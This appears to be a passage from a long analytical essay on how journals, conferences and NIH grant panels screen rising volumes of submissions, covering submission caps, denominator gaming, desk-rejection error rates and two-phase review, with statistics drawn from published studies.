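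Bichler and Gopal think this is a realistic concern. Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by about 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and the study they cite suggests that editors reject many of the additional papers for contributing too little rather than for technical errors. A screen that only looks for errors would let those papers through. Bichler and Gopal also assume that the screen never rejects a sound paper, so their estimate of its benefit is probably too high.

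### Limiting what comes in

Even with good routing, review queues can grow if too many tasks are started. Lin and Zhang simulated a policy that stops giving workers new tasks of a type once the number in progress reaches a target, which leaves room for rework. Another policy used the same routing but started new tasks whenever a worker was free. It completed about as many tasks, but its review queues grew without limit. Under the first policy, surplus tasks wait before anyone has worked on them, and some leave the queue before being started.

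An organisation can set such a limit for its own AI systems, but a preprint server or conference has to impose it on authors, who may object or find a way around it.

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has allowed each submitter two new papers per calendar month across all subjects. In arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, the time it took to write independent papers limited how many most people could submit, and moderators could restrict the few who submitted far more. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. According to CERN Courier, the number of submissions that arXiv holds for closer review has risen even faster than its rejection rate.

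Rejected papers count toward the limit, but papers that a co-author submits do not, according to theHigherGeometer's (2026) summary of the rules. The blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns to submit. Times Higher Education counted 4% more submissions in October, the first month of the cap, than in September. The cap has not brought the load down, though submissions might have risen further without it.

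ICLR set two limits for its 2027 conference. Nobody may be an author of more than 20 submissions, and authors may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. The organisers say that they have too few experts for a fast-growing field, and that AI now lets people produce "paper-shaped objects" without understanding the claims in them.

The one-paper limit probably has the larger effect. A fifth of submissions to the 2026 conference had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and roughly 40% of those came from authors with several such papers. The conference rejected a quarter of this group without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. A paper in the group therefore had perhaps two-fifths of the usual chance of acceptance, although the organisers say many were excellent. By contrast,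 fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers, and nobody had more than 20 accepted. The organisers say 20 is not a reasonable number for one person, but they feared a lower limit at short notice would hurt junior researchers in large groups.

They also admit that the rules will hurt some good researchers. People from other fields may not count as qualified reviewers, and a junior researcher may have several good papers waiting after poor reviews elsewhere. The one-paper limit also gives newcomers a reason to offer authorship to a qualified reviewer who did none of the work. The 20-paper limit is partly meant to stop anyone from doing this on a large scale.

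CVPR, a computer vision conference, had a looser limit of 25 submissions per author in 2025. In 2026, ICML instead targeted authors who divide one idea among many papers. Its reviewers must treat an author's other submissions as prior work, so a small variation on a companion paper no longer counts as new. This does not penalise an author with several distinct results, but reviewers have to compare the papers, which takes some of the time that a numerical cap would save.

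A cap on submissions makes authors do the first round of screening. Someone with five papers and room for one will presumably submit the one they think is best, and they know the work better than an editor with ten minutes. But the cap also excludes a prolific author's fifth-best paper, which is sometimes better than another author's best. A later section covers simulations of how caps affect which papers a conference selects.

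### Inflating the denominator

Mass submission can also change which genuine papers a conference accepts. Shan, Gao and colleagues point out in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) that many conferences accept a nearly constant share of submissions. NeurIPS accepted an average of 25.5% of submissions from 2021 to 2025, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, while the number of submissions more than doubled.

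Suppose a conference always accepts 25%. If it receives four papers, it accepts one. If somebody adds eight worthless papers, it accepts three of the twelve, and if reviewers reject all eight, three of the four genuine papers get in. In general,

acceptance rate for genuine papers = target rate × (1 + fake papers ÷ genuine papers).

Someone could therefore submit thousands of AI-written papers just to improve the odds that a few other papers will be accepted. Shan and colleagues describe this as a potential threat but do not report a case.

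Most authors seem to have little incentive to submit fake papers, because the benefit goes to everyone with a genuine paper. At a conference with 30,000 genuine submissions, raising their acceptance rate from 25% to 30% would take 6,000 fakes. Writing them would cost between $14,000 and $90,000, based on the $2.33 to $15 per paper that Shan and colleagues cite. Someone with ten average papers would gain half an acceptance, though the gain could be much larger for someone whose papers all fall just below the cut. In any case, the burden on reviewers would be far greater than on the attacker, since reviewing the fakes would take about 36,000 hours at three two-hour reviews per paper.

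This can happen without anyone intending it. If AI adds many weak papers and the conference keeps its acceptance rate at 25%, the standard for the remaining papers falls in the same way, so a steady acceptance rate is poor evidence that standards haven't changed.

Shan and colleagues' main remedy is to set a range for the number of accepted papers in advance, regardless of how many are submitted. Extra submissions would then no longer create extra places, but the conference would have to reject good work in an unusually strong year, and reviewers would still have to read every submission. A submission fee, which the AI conference IJCAI introduced in 2026, makes mass submission expensive but also deters researchers with little funding. Limits on submissions per person avoid that problem, but they work only if the conference can stop one person from registering under many names.

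## How often editors' desk rejections are wrong

At selective journals, an editor does most of the initial screening and can desk-reject a manuscript without sending it to reviewers. Nikolić (2026) writes in *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* that one editor usually decides quickly, from the title, the abstract and a brief look at the rest. Editors at *Science* desk-reject about 80% of submissions, according to the University of Vermont, whose researchers helped analyse the journal's records.

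Many desk-rejected manuscripts later appear in other journals, so researchers can count their citations. Citations are a poor measure of quality, but nearly all of the evidence relies on them.

### The 14 most-cited papers

In the best-known study, Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62. Editors at one or more of the three desk-rejected 772 manuscripts, or 77%. Some news accounts, including Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014), give this number as 722. Other journals later published 757 of the 946 rejected manuscripts. The remaining 189 disappeared or changed too much to be recognized.

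On average, the editors chose well. Accepted papers received the most citations, followed by papers rejected after review and then desk-rejected papers. But the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, roughly the top 2% of those eventually published. Editors had rejected 12 of the 14 at the desk, according to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), a Phys.org report that reprints the study's abstract. If those 14 papers are the targets, editors missed 86% of them at the desk, though the 12 they missed made up only 1.6% of their desk rejections.

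Siler and colleagues concluded that peer review may be ill-suited to recognising the most important work. The blog post *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* criticised *Science*, *Nature* and Retraction Watch for uncritically repeating the publisher's version of this claim.

### What a blind screen would have done

Twelve out of 14 is less damning than it sounds, because the editors desk-rejected about three-quarters of all manuscripts. Desk-rejecting 77% of manuscripts at random would have turned away about 11 of the 14 on average, and 12 or more about a third of the time.

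It is no more surprising that all 14 failed to get into the three journals. The journals accepted 62 of the roughly 800 manuscripts that were eventually published somewhere. If they had chosen 62 of these at random, they would have accepted one of the top 14 on average, and none of them about a third of the time.

The 77% may be slightly too high for this purpose, because the 14 papers were all published and some of the desk-rejected manuscripts never were. If the editors had desk-rejected all 189 manuscripts that disappeared, their rate for the rest would be 71%. *Predictors of publication* (Lee, Boyd and colleagues, 2006), an earlier study of submissions to the same journals in the same two years, reports 777 outright rejections among 1,107 manuscripts, or 70%. The table shows the result under these and other assumptions about how often the editors turn away a top paper.

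| Chance that the desk rejects a top paper | Expected desk rejections among 14 | Chance of 12 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.6% |
| 60% | 8.4 | 4% |
| 70% | 9.8 | 16% |
| 77% | 10.7 | 33% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 84% |

Editors desk-rejected 12 of the 14 top papers, which is good evidence against the idea that they are much better at spotting top papers than at choosing among ordinary ones. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, a screen whose scores correlated at 0.54 with later citations would have desk-rejected only three or four of the 14. Even at a correlation of 0.2, the screen would reject 60% of top papers, and 12 rejections out of 14 would be unusual.

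Fourteen papers are too few to show whether editors are biased against the best work or can't tell it apart from the rest. The data would fit well if biased editors rejected 90% of top papers, but also if editors rejected top papers at the same rate as others.

The number 14 also comes from where the run of rejections ends and was not fixed in advance, so the journals presumably accepted the 15th most-cited paper. Among the top 15, a blind screen would desk-reject 12 or more about half the time.

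Whether reviewers and editors dislike unconventional ideas is a separate question, which a later section takes up with better evidence.

### A much larger study with a happier result

Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about ecology. They asked authors for the submission histories of 52,543 papers published in 146 journals between 2009 and 2015. The usable answers covered 10,580 manuscripts and 16,981 submissions.

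A manuscript counted as high-impact if its citations would put it in the top tenth for the journal. At the average journal, high-impact manuscripts were 23% as likely as ordinary ones to be desk-rejected, and 41% as likely to be rejected after review. By this measure, editors did better at the desk than the full review process did. If the medical editors had done as well, they would have desk-rejected two or three of their top 14 manuscripts rather than 12.

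Paine and Fox also counted mistaken rejections. Among rejected manuscripts later published in a journal with a lower impact factor (the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles), 3.8% received more citations than the median paper in the journal that rejected them. They also found that 9.2% of rejected manuscripts became high-impact papers in the journal that published them.

The 9.2% figure is weak evidence of how often desk rejections are wrong. A tenth of any journal's papers are in its top tenth by definition, so a figure close to 10% means only that rejected papers reached the top tenth about as often as other papers in the journals that later published them. Most of them had moved to a lower-ranked journal, where a paper can do very well even if the higher-ranked journal had good reason to reject it.

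The 3.8% is more useful, but it is a false omission rate (the share of rejected papers that would have beaten the journal's median paper) rather than a miss rate (the share of above-median papers that were rejected). The difference is large at selective journals. The survey reports that its median journal rejected 15.7% of submissions. That journal would reject 157 of 1,000 submissions, and 6 of those would have beaten its median paper. About half of the 843 papers it accepted would also beat the median, so it would miss 6 of 427 such papers, or 1.4%.

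A journal that accepts 6% of submissions, like the three medical journals, would accept 60 papers out of 1,000, and 30 of those would beat its median. If 3.8% of the 940 rejected papers would also have beaten it, that adds another 36, and the journal would have missed more than half of the submissions that beat its median. Paine and Fox found that the 3.8% did not vary with a journal's impact factor, so there is some reason to apply it here. This calculation is still only an illustration, because it assumes that manuscripts that were never published had the same chance of success as those published elsewhere.

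### Weaknesses of the survey

The questionnaire went only to published authors, 24% of whom replied, so the survey misses papers that never found a journal. Paine and Fox think these were mostly weak, in which case the survey makes editors look worse than they are. Authors also seem to have left out some of their rejections. At the five journals that supplied their own figures, the rejection rates authors reported were 58% to 71% of the true ones. Authors were somewhat more likely to reply if their paper had below-median citations for its journal, and also more likely to reply if it appeared in a higher-ranked journal. These two biases may partly cancel out.

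A more serious problem is that publication in a prominent journal attracts citations. An accepted paper is therefore more likely to be cited as often as that journal's top tenth than the same paper would have been after a rejection, which makes editors look more perceptive than they are. Paine and Fox acknowledge this effect, and one of their comparisons largely avoids it. Rejected manuscripts that moved to a journal of similar rank received 16% fewer citations than the typical paper there that had never been rejected.

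Both authors edited journals in the sample, which is a reason to read their optimistic conclusion with some care, although the data are public.

### How both studies can be right

The two studies agree about ordinary papers. In both medicine and ecology, the manuscripts that editors turned away later received fewer citations than those they kept. The studies disagree about the most cited papers, which they define differently. In the ecology study, one paper in ten counts as high-impact, while Siler's 14 papers were about one in sixty. An editor may be able to recognise a strong paper in the field without being able to tell which strong papers thousands of people will cite.

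Another possible explanation is that the journals differ in selectivity. Most of the ecology journals accepted the large majority of submissions, so a good paper only had to avoid looking weak. The medical journals accepted one manuscript in sixteen, so a good paper had to look better than nearly all the others. But within ecology, journals with higher impact factors were generally better at keeping future high-impact papers, which counts against this explanation. Some of the most prominent ecology journals, though, were no better at this than much less prominent ones.

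A smaller study of one journal had a result closer to the ecology one. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* (Casnici, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2017) looked for later versions of 456 manuscripts that the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* had rejected between 1997 and 2011, at the desk or after review, and found them for 183. Those that appeared in other journals averaged 13.7 citations, compared with 34.4 for the journal's own articles.

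Eleven of the 183 would have been among the journal's ten most-cited papers of their year. Over 14 years there were about 140 such places, so the journal missed perhaps 7% of the papers that reached that level. But the study provides little evidence about the rarest successes, because the top ten is a generous standard for a journal that published only about 35 articles a year, and the researchers couldn't trace 273 of the manuscripts.

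### Rejections for lack of fit

Some of the 12 desk rejections in medicine may not have been mistakes. Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, replied to Siler's study as executive editor of *The BMJ*. She wrote that the journal's research editors look for such things as a likely effect on clinical practice and broad interest to readers, and do not try to select papers that will be cited. She also distinguished between judging whether a study is sound, which needs specialists, and choosing what suits a journal's readers, which editors do routinely.

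Poor fit is a fair defence of any single desk rejection. A laboratory method that thousands of biologists use may have no place in a journal for practising doctors. It is harder to accept as a full defence of a journal's desk rejections overall, because a journal that rejected papers mainly for fit would still have to show that its editors judge fit well, and nobody has measured that.

Editors would probably do poorly if they did select for citations. Schroter, Weber and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Editors' Abilities to Estimate Citation Potential of Research Manuscripts*, asked ten *BMJ* editors to predict whether manuscripts would get no citations, fewer than the journal's average, about the average, or more. The editors put between 31% and 54% of manuscripts in the correct category. About 57% of the manuscripts ended up below average, so always guessing "below average" would have beaten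 nearly all of the editors, and perhaps all. However, these manuscripts had already passed the desk and gone through review. Manuscripts are harder to tell apart once the weakest are gone, so the test is weaker evidence about editors' skill at the desk.

Evidence from economics better isolates the editor's decision. In *What Do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2017) studied about 30,000 submissions to four leading journals, whose desk-rejection rates ranged from 20% to 60%. They compared papers that editors rejected at the desk with papers that editors rejected after review. The reviewed papers had roughly 80% more citations, and publication in the journal can't explain the difference because neither group was published there. Reviewers' suggestions could explain some of the gap, but it seems too large for them to be the main reason, so editors evidently learn something from a quick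 reading.

Lee and Boyd's study also provides evidence that does not depend on citations. Two people scored the methods of 63 accepted manuscripts and 60 that the medical journals had rejected outright, matched by journal and type of study. Each additional 0.1 point on a scale from 0 to 2 raised the odds of acceptance by 39%. The accepted papers had also passed peer review, so the difference in scores can't be attributed entirely to the editors' decisions.

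### Would another editor have decided differently?

A journal can check whether its editors agree with each other long before there are citations to count. If they don't, whether a manuscript is desk-rejected depends partly on which editor reads it.

*Desk Rejection Decisions* (Künzli, von dem Knesebeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at the *International Journal of Public Health*, where fewer than 5% of invited scientists now agree to review. The journal's three chief editors separately screened the same 30 manuscripts and desk-rejected 47%, 80% and 60% of them. All three made the same decision on 43% of the manuscripts. If they had decided at random at those rates, they would have done so on about 27%. Of the 16 manuscripts that the most lenient editor wanted to send out for review, only three had the support of both other editors.

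The editors disagreed mostly about novelty, originality and similar qualities that the journal had never defined. Agreement rose to 67% after they considered second opinions. This shows that editors can persuade each other, but not that their new decisions were better.

The journal now routinely asks a second editor for an opinion, but only on manuscripts that the first editor wants to send to reviewers. This can keep weak papers from taking up reviewers' time, but it can't help a good paper that the first editor has rejected, because no second editor sees it.

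At *Biological Conservation*, editors agreed more often. Primack, Descoteaux and colleagues (2019), in *Are scientific editors reliable gatekeepers of the publication process?*, gave ten editors the same 40 manuscripts from the previous year. The journal had desk-rejected half of them and sent the other half to reviewers. At least seven of the ten editors agreed on 73% of the manuscripts; if they had tossed coins, that would have happened on about 34%. On average, 70% of the editors would also have rejected a manuscript that the journal had rejected, and 67% would also have sent out one that it had sent to reviewers.

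So a different editor would have sent about three in ten of these rejected manuscripts out for review. The chief editor had already removed the clearly unsuitable manuscripts, so this figure covers only the less obvious cases, and agreement over all submissions is probably higher. Primack and colleagues suggest asking one or two more editors about any less obvious case. Unlike the public health journal's rule, this would give some rejected papers another chance.

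In the ecology survey, each rejection, at the desk or later, delayed publication by an average of 234 days.

Few journals run tests of this kind. Nikolić objects that editors often desk-reject papers without giving a reason or allowing an appeal, and proposes that journals record specific grounds for rejection and measure how consistent their editors are.

### Prestige at the desk

An editor who has ten minutes for a paper may also consider who wrote it. In the *Science* data, which include its sister journal *Science Advances*, the journals accepted 11.6% of manuscripts from the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% from the least prestigious. LaBerge, Zhang and colleagues analysed 110,303 of these submissions in *Manuscript Characteristics Associated With Editorial Review and Peer Review Outcomes*. They attribute the associations between outcomes and prestige, team size, topic and country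 mainly to the editors rather than the outside reviewers.

The researchers could not assess the manuscripts themselves, and they warn against reading the gap as proof of bias. Well-funded institutions may send better papers. But papers from elite institutions were also rejected more often once they were under review, as one would expect if editors had given them the benefit of the doubt. According to *Uptake and outcome of manuscripts in Nature journals by review model*, editors rejected 92% of manuscripts outright when the authors had chosen double-blind review, in which reviewers don't learn the authors' names, and 77% when they had not. This difference is also hard to interpret, because authors who expect their names to count against them may be the most likely to choose double-blind review.

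To tell favouritism from good judgement, one has to know how the papers did afterwards. Card and DellaVigna had citation data for economics papers, and it is evidence against favouritism towards prolific authors. Desk-rejected papers by prolific authors received more citations on average than papers by previously unpublished authors that editors sent to reviewers. If citations measure quality, editors were rejecting better papers than some of those they sent to review.

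Prolific authors might attract more citations than their work deserves, so Card and DellaVigna asked economists to compare pairs of published papers and say how many citations each should have. Adjusting for the answers reduced the prolific authors' citation advantage by only 2% (standard error 5%). Card and DellaVigna conclude that editors and reviewers hold prolific authors to a higher standard, perhaps to support newcomers.

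Economics editors accept a larger share of papers from prolific authors than from others with similar reviews, but a smaller share than the citations would justify. A well-known group can therefore have a higher acceptance rate even when editors hold it to a higher standard. The gap at *Science* doesn't show which group its editors favor, and the published analysis lacks the citation counts for rejected papers that could settle the question.

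## What grant panels and conferences lose by early triage

Researchers can track many desk-rejected papers to other journals, but a rejected grant application may never become a project, so nobody can check how well it would have done. The evidence on grants therefore comes mostly from comparing a panel's first scores with its final ones. The evidence from conferences is better because a few papers received full review regardless of how they did in the first stage, some by accident and some by lottery.

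### How NIH panels decide what to discuss

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sends each biomedical grant application to a panel of scientists. Three members read it before the meeting and give it preliminary scores. The panel then sets aside roughly the weaker half of its applications without a full discussion, as Haggerty and Fenton (2018) describe in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*. It discusses the rest, and the whole panel votes on a final score for each.

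This screen takes a lot of expert time, since three specialists read every application before the panel drops any. Triage saves only meeting time, but if 25 people discuss an application for 15 minutes, that is more than six hours of their time.

*An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* (Martin, Kopstein and Janice, 2010) compared the preliminary and final scores of 1,395 applications for NIH's standard research grant, which 61 panels had discussed for the January 2009 funding round. Scores ran from 1.0 (best) to 5.0. The average preliminary score had a correlation of 0.78 with the final score, the higher of the two values used earlier in the bell-curve model.

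Each row of the table shows where applications with a given preliminary score ended up. The headings give estimated ranks among all applications, including those the panels did not discuss.

| Average preliminary score | Final 1.00–1.45 (best 12%) | Final 1.46–1.60 (12–19%) | Final 1.61–1.75 (19–25%) | Final 1.76–3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00–1.45 | 85% | 11% | 3% | 2% |
| 1.46–1.60 | 34% | 37% | 16% | 13% |
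| 1.61–1.75 | 9% | 17% | 34% | 40% |
| 1.76–3.00 | 1% | 3% | 9% | 87% |

Only 4% of the applications in the weakest preliminary band rose into the best 19%. That cutoff was about where the funding line fell, since NIH funded 17% of such applications from 2010 to 2013, according to *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (Eblen, Wagner and colleagues, 2016). Large improvements were rare, though one application's score improved from 2.60 to 1.43. Discussion lowered an application's standing slightly more often than it raised it.

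Discussion mattered much more for applications closer to the funding line. Of those with preliminary scores between 1.61 and 1.75, 26% moved to a better band and 40% to a worse one. Triage at the halfway mark is fairly safe because it removes applications that are far from being funded, not because the first three reviewers are usually right about close cases.

The table also allows a rough estimate of what a stricter cut would have lost. Martin and colleagues do not say how many applications started in each band, but their percentages are consistent only if about 47% started in the weakest one. Of those roughly 650 applications, six or seven reached the best band, out of about 320 that finished there. If the panels had refused to discuss the weakest band, they would therefore have lost about 2% of the applications that finished in the best 12%, and about 5% of those in the best 19%. Because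 the table rounds to whole percentages, the 2% could be anything from 1% to 3%.

### Why the scores cannot show what triage missed

All of these applications had survived triage. Those the panels set aside got no final score, so nobody knows how many a discussion would have rescued. They had generally started with lower scores, so they would presumably have risen even less often than the weakest band. Extrapolating from this, triage probably lost well below 2% of the best applications.

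In 2009, a panel could skip discussing an application only if its members agreed unanimously, so any member who thought the first reviewers had misjudged it could insist on a discussion. The discussed applications therefore already included some of those most likely to benefit from discussion, which made them different from the skipped ones.

The correlation of 0.78 is distorted in both directions. Leaving out the weaker half narrows the range of scores, which lowers the correlation. If the panels had dropped exactly the lower half by preliminary score, the standard correction would raise 0.78 to about 0.90 for all applications. But the three assigned reviewers opened the discussion and voted on the final score, and any other member who wanted to go more than half a point outside their range had to explain why to the panel. The final score therefore partly reflects the preliminary scores,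 and a panel that had never heard from those three might have disagreed with them more often. Both 0.78 and 0.90 measure agreement with the panel's verdicts, which are noisy, rather than with the quality of the research.

### NIH's stricter cut since 2025

NIH panels now discuss a smaller share of applications. A US government shutdown in autumn 2025 forced NIH to cancel over 370 panel meetings, which were due to review more than 24,000 applications. In response, Reed (2025), then acting director of NIH's Center for Scientific Review, announced in *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review* that panels would discuss the top 30% to 35% of applications instead of about half. They would label the middle third "competitive but not discussed" and the rest not competitive. This would let nearly all meetings finish within a day.

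In September 2026, after the emergency had ended, NIH extended the emergency measure to the January 2027 round, citing the volume of applications (*Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, 2026). It already had more than 35,000 applications under review for that round, before the deadlines for small-business grants, compared with a previous record of 33,640. NIH has also found savings by moving all of its peer review into one centre, but NIH (2026) attributes most of these to economies of scale, such as needing fewer staff to manage the panels, which do little to help the scientists who have to read the applications.

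Reed told applicants that the change would not affect their likelihood of funding. That can't be strictly true if discussion sometimes rescues an application, but the average effect may well be small. With a correlation of 0.90, the bell-curve model implies that a panel discussing its top half loses about 0.2% of the applications it would have placed in the best 12%, and a panel discussing its top third loses about 2%. The 2009 scores give a similar figure, since dropping the weakest band would have left about 27% of all applications for discussion. The stricter cut may therefore have increased the loss tenfold while keeping it low.

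Applications in the middle third have another way to get funded. They receive three written critiques but no overall score, and NIH's program staff may recommend them to the director of the relevant institute. NIH's *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026) lists program priorities, portfolio balance and available funds among the grounds for doing so. This should help a decent application on a topic that an institute wants. It seems less likely to help one that the three reviewers misunderstood, because the staff have those reviewers' critiques but no panel discussion to weigh against them.

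Applicants can also resubmit. Among the 123,707 applications that Eblen and colleagues analysed, panels discussed 51% of first submissions and 74% of first resubmissions. NIH funded 11% of all first submissions and 31% of all first resubmissions. These figures don't show how well undiscussed applications do on a second attempt, because many of the resubmissions had been discussed and narrowly turned down the first time, and some discouraged applicants never resubmitted.

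The same data give some idea of whether triage favours certain applicants. Panels discussed 64% of applications from the 30 best-funded institutions and 49% of those from institutions ranked below 200th. The discussed applications from the lower-ranked institutions scored slightly worse, whereas one would expect them to score better if panels had held them to a higher standard at triage. Panels may have held early-career scientists to a lower standard, which would fit NIH's guidance to take career stage into account. They discussed 61% of early-career scientists' applications and 59% of experienced scientists', but the discussed early-career applications scored clearly worse. However, average scores are only a rough guide to the standard applied at triage, and a panel that is biased at triage may be equally biased when it votes.

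### Two full reviews before rejection at AAAI

AAAI, a large AI conference, reviewed papers in two phases in 2021. Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues (2022), who helped run the conference, describe the design in *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences*. Every paper first got two full reviews. If both reviewers recommended rejection and were sufficiently confident, AAAI rejected the paper at once and sent the reviews to the authors, who had no chance to reply. Every other paper got at least two more reviews, an author response and a discussion.

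In the first phase AAAI received 7,133 papers and rejected 2,615 of them, or 37%. The organisers could have estimated how many of these they would otherwise have accepted by promoting a random few to the second phase. They didn't, but they noticed afterwards that something similar had happened by accident. AAAI had promoted papers regardless of their scores when a review was missing or the reviewers lacked confidence. It eventually accepted 16 of these 231 papers.

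Each of the 231 papers received at least four confident reviews, so the researchers could pick two of a paper's reviews at random and check whether that pair would have led to an early rejection. If two of a paper's four reviews were negative, one of the six possible pairs would have led to its early rejection. Of all the early rejections these draws produced, 2.9% were of papers the conference had accepted.

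Applying this false omission rate to the 2,615 rejections gives about 76 papers that AAAI would otherwise have accepted. AAAI accepted 1,692 papers, according to Synced's *AAAI 2021 Announces Paper Totals* (2020), but 268 of them skipped the first phase through a fast track for papers with fairly good scores from two other conferences. The other 1,424 passed the screen. Adding the 76 brings that total to 1,500, so the screen missed about 5% of the papers AAAI would otherwise have accepted, compared with 37% if it had rejected 37% of papers at random.

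The true loss may be considerably larger, because the 231 papers were not typical. AAAI accepted only 7% of them, compared with 20% of all papers that entered the first phase, even though many of those were rejected early. Papers that reviewers neglect or feel unsure about are perhaps weaker on average, and in a weaker group, a paper with two negative reviews is less likely to be a good one that had bad luck. If two negative reviews are equally strong evidence in both groups, an overall acceptance rate of 20% instead of 7% raises the 2.9% to about 9%. AAAI would then have lost about 240 papers, or one in seven of those it would have accepted without early rejection.

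That adjustment could be too large, because the accepted papers in a weak group were probably borderline and more likely than most accepted papers to draw two negative reviews. The estimate also depends on only 16 accepted papers, most of which can't have had many negative reviews. A loss of 5% to 15% seems a reasonable estimate.

Early rejection let AAAI put more effort into the remaining papers. Giving two reviews to each paper rejected early and four to each of the rest took about 23,300 reviews, 18% fewer than the roughly 28,500 needed to give every paper four. The extra reviews were useful because the average score of a paper near the acceptance line could move by up to two points on a ten-point scale depending on which three reviewers it got.

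When reviews were split into two phases, second-phase reviewers gave scores 0.29 points lower on average than first-phase reviewers. Anyone who runs a tiered system could mistake this gap for leniency in the first phase, but selection can also produce it. Papers that were lucky in their first two reviews went through, and later reviewers tended to be less generous to them, while unlucky papers never got the later reviews that might have been kinder. Leyton-Brown and colleagues simulated reviewers who behaved identically in both phases and still found a gap of 0.18 points, about two-thirds of the real one.

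### Quicker first readings

In 2020 IJCAI, another AI conference, also rejected papers after a skim by senior reviewers and area chairs (who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers). The organiser then did what AAAI had not and sent 100 of the rejected papers, which he called "lottery winners", to full review under a different senior reviewer and area chair. *Lessons learned from Summary Reject phase* reports that the conference accepted eight of them, a false omission rate of about 8%. With only 100 papers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The organiser adds that counting these eight rejections as mistakes assumes that full review is flawless.

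NeurIPS used a lighter version in the same year. Over three weeks, area chairs skimmed more than 9,000 papers, more senior chairs checked the ones they wanted to reject, and 11% were turned away. Some authors were unhappy, and Synced (2020) quotes a Reddit complaint that it had become "a super noisy process". Leyton-Brown and colleagues report that NeurIPS dropped the procedure in 2021 because of the negative feedback. Nobody seems to have measured how many good papers it lost, but even a random cut of that size would have lost only 11% of them.

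ASPLOS, a computer systems conference, received 398 submissions for 2021, up from 232 five years earlier, according to SIGOPS's *A New ASPLOS Conference Submission Process*. The conference required authors to add a two-page abstract explaining the problem, key insights and results, and asked reviewers to start from it. An account published by SIGARCH, a computer architecture society, says that most authors followed the template and wrote good digests. About 55% of the papers went on to the second round. Contrary to Leyton-Brown and colleagues, who write that authors submitted the full paper only in the second round, ASPLOS's *Information for Authors* asked for both documents at the start and gave reviewers access to both, so a reviewer who doubted the abstract could check the paper.

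The US National Science Foundation (NSF) went further in environmental biology, where scientists first submitted only a four-page preliminary proposal. NSF ended this requirement in 2018. It now accepts full proposals at any time of year and no longer limits how many each scientist can submit. NSF's *Implementation of "No-Deadline," Full-proposal Submission Process for Most Programs* says the reason is to encourage research across disciplines. The change is therefore weak evidence either way about whether preliminary proposals had lost good projects.

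Such short texts are somewhat worrying. In the NIH data, the score for a project's approach, meaning its methods and plan, was the best predictor of both its overall score and its chance of funding. Four pages leave little room for methods, and two leave even less. The same problem arises in the conference design proposed by Arbuzov and colleagues, where authors' peers would rank papers from short summaries. They admit that an unsound paper could rank well on its summary, which is their main reason for having an AI check the full paper first. Their simulation, though, assumes that a summary reveals a paper's quality as well as the full paper does. This assumption favors their design, and nobody has tested it.

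Many quick readings can also take as long as one full review. In that proposal, 20 people would each spend about six minutes on a summary, which adds up to the two hours a full review takes. Individual whims matter much less with 20 readers than with one, but none of the readers can spot a flaw that the summary leaves out.

### What keeps the losses low

| First stage | What the first readers saw | Protection against a mistaken rejection | Stopped work that would have succeeded |
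|---|---|---|---|
| NIH before late 2025 | Full application, three reviewers | Any panel member could insist on discussion | Unknown, probably very low |
| NIH now | Full application, three reviewers | Staff may recommend the middle third | Unknown |
| AAAI 2021 | Full paper, two full reviews | Missing or unsure reviews led to more reviews | 2.9%, perhaps 9% |
| IJCAI 2020 | A skim of the paper | A senior reviewer and an area chair on each paper | 8% |
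| NeurIPS 2020 | A skim of the paper | Senior chairs checked each rejection | Unknown |
| ASPLOS 2021 | Two-page abstract | Reviewers could consult the full paper | Unknown |

A skim takes much less time at the start than full reviews. If it takes ten minutes, area chairs can skim 9,000 papers in 1,500 hours, while giving each paper two two-hour reviews would take 36,000. But the skim is an extra step, and the papers that pass still need all their reviews. If NeurIPS otherwise gave each paper three two-hour reviews, rejecting 11% after a skim saved about 6,000 hours, or 4,500 after subtracting the skimming, which is only 8% of the total reviewing time. AAAI's first stage doesn't add an extra step, because its two reviews still count for the papers that go on.

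Requiring two readers to agree before a paper is rejected should help. If each reviewer wrongly rejects a good paper a quarter of the time and their errors are independent, both will reject it only about 6% of the time. The true figure will be higher because real reviewers share training and tastes, so they often make the same mistake. What happens when a reader is unsure matters just as much. AAAI gave papers whose reader was unsure another review, whereas an area chair with no strong opinion after a skim still has to put the paper in one pile or the other.

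Letting rejected work back into review can take little effort. NIH's old rule required no extra work unless a panel member used it. PLDI, a programming languages conference, has waited for three reviews and then let authors respond before rejecting a paper early. ICML also allowed a response when it first tried two-phase reviewing in 2009, but abandoned the system in 2011 because so much of the work was manual and the conference kept growing. AAAI gave authors no opportunity to point out a reviewer's mistake on 2,615 papers.

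The gap between the first cutoff and the final one probably matters more than any of these features. From 2010 to 2013, NIH panels discussed 58% of applications and NIH funded 17%, so an application had to be badly misjudged to lose a grant at triage. The medical journals in Siler's study rejected a much larger share of submissions at the first cut, which left less room for error, and their editors read far less of each manuscript.

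The measurements are too few to separate these explanations. The organisers estimated a lower error rate for AAAI's two full reviews than for IJCAI's skim (2.9% against 8%), but the two rates are about the same after the adjustment for the unusual papers in AAAI's accidental experiment. The conferences may also have differed in the share of papers they cut and the number of good papers they received, so a quick skim could be nearly as good as two full reviews or much worse.

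## When expert reviewers disagree with each other

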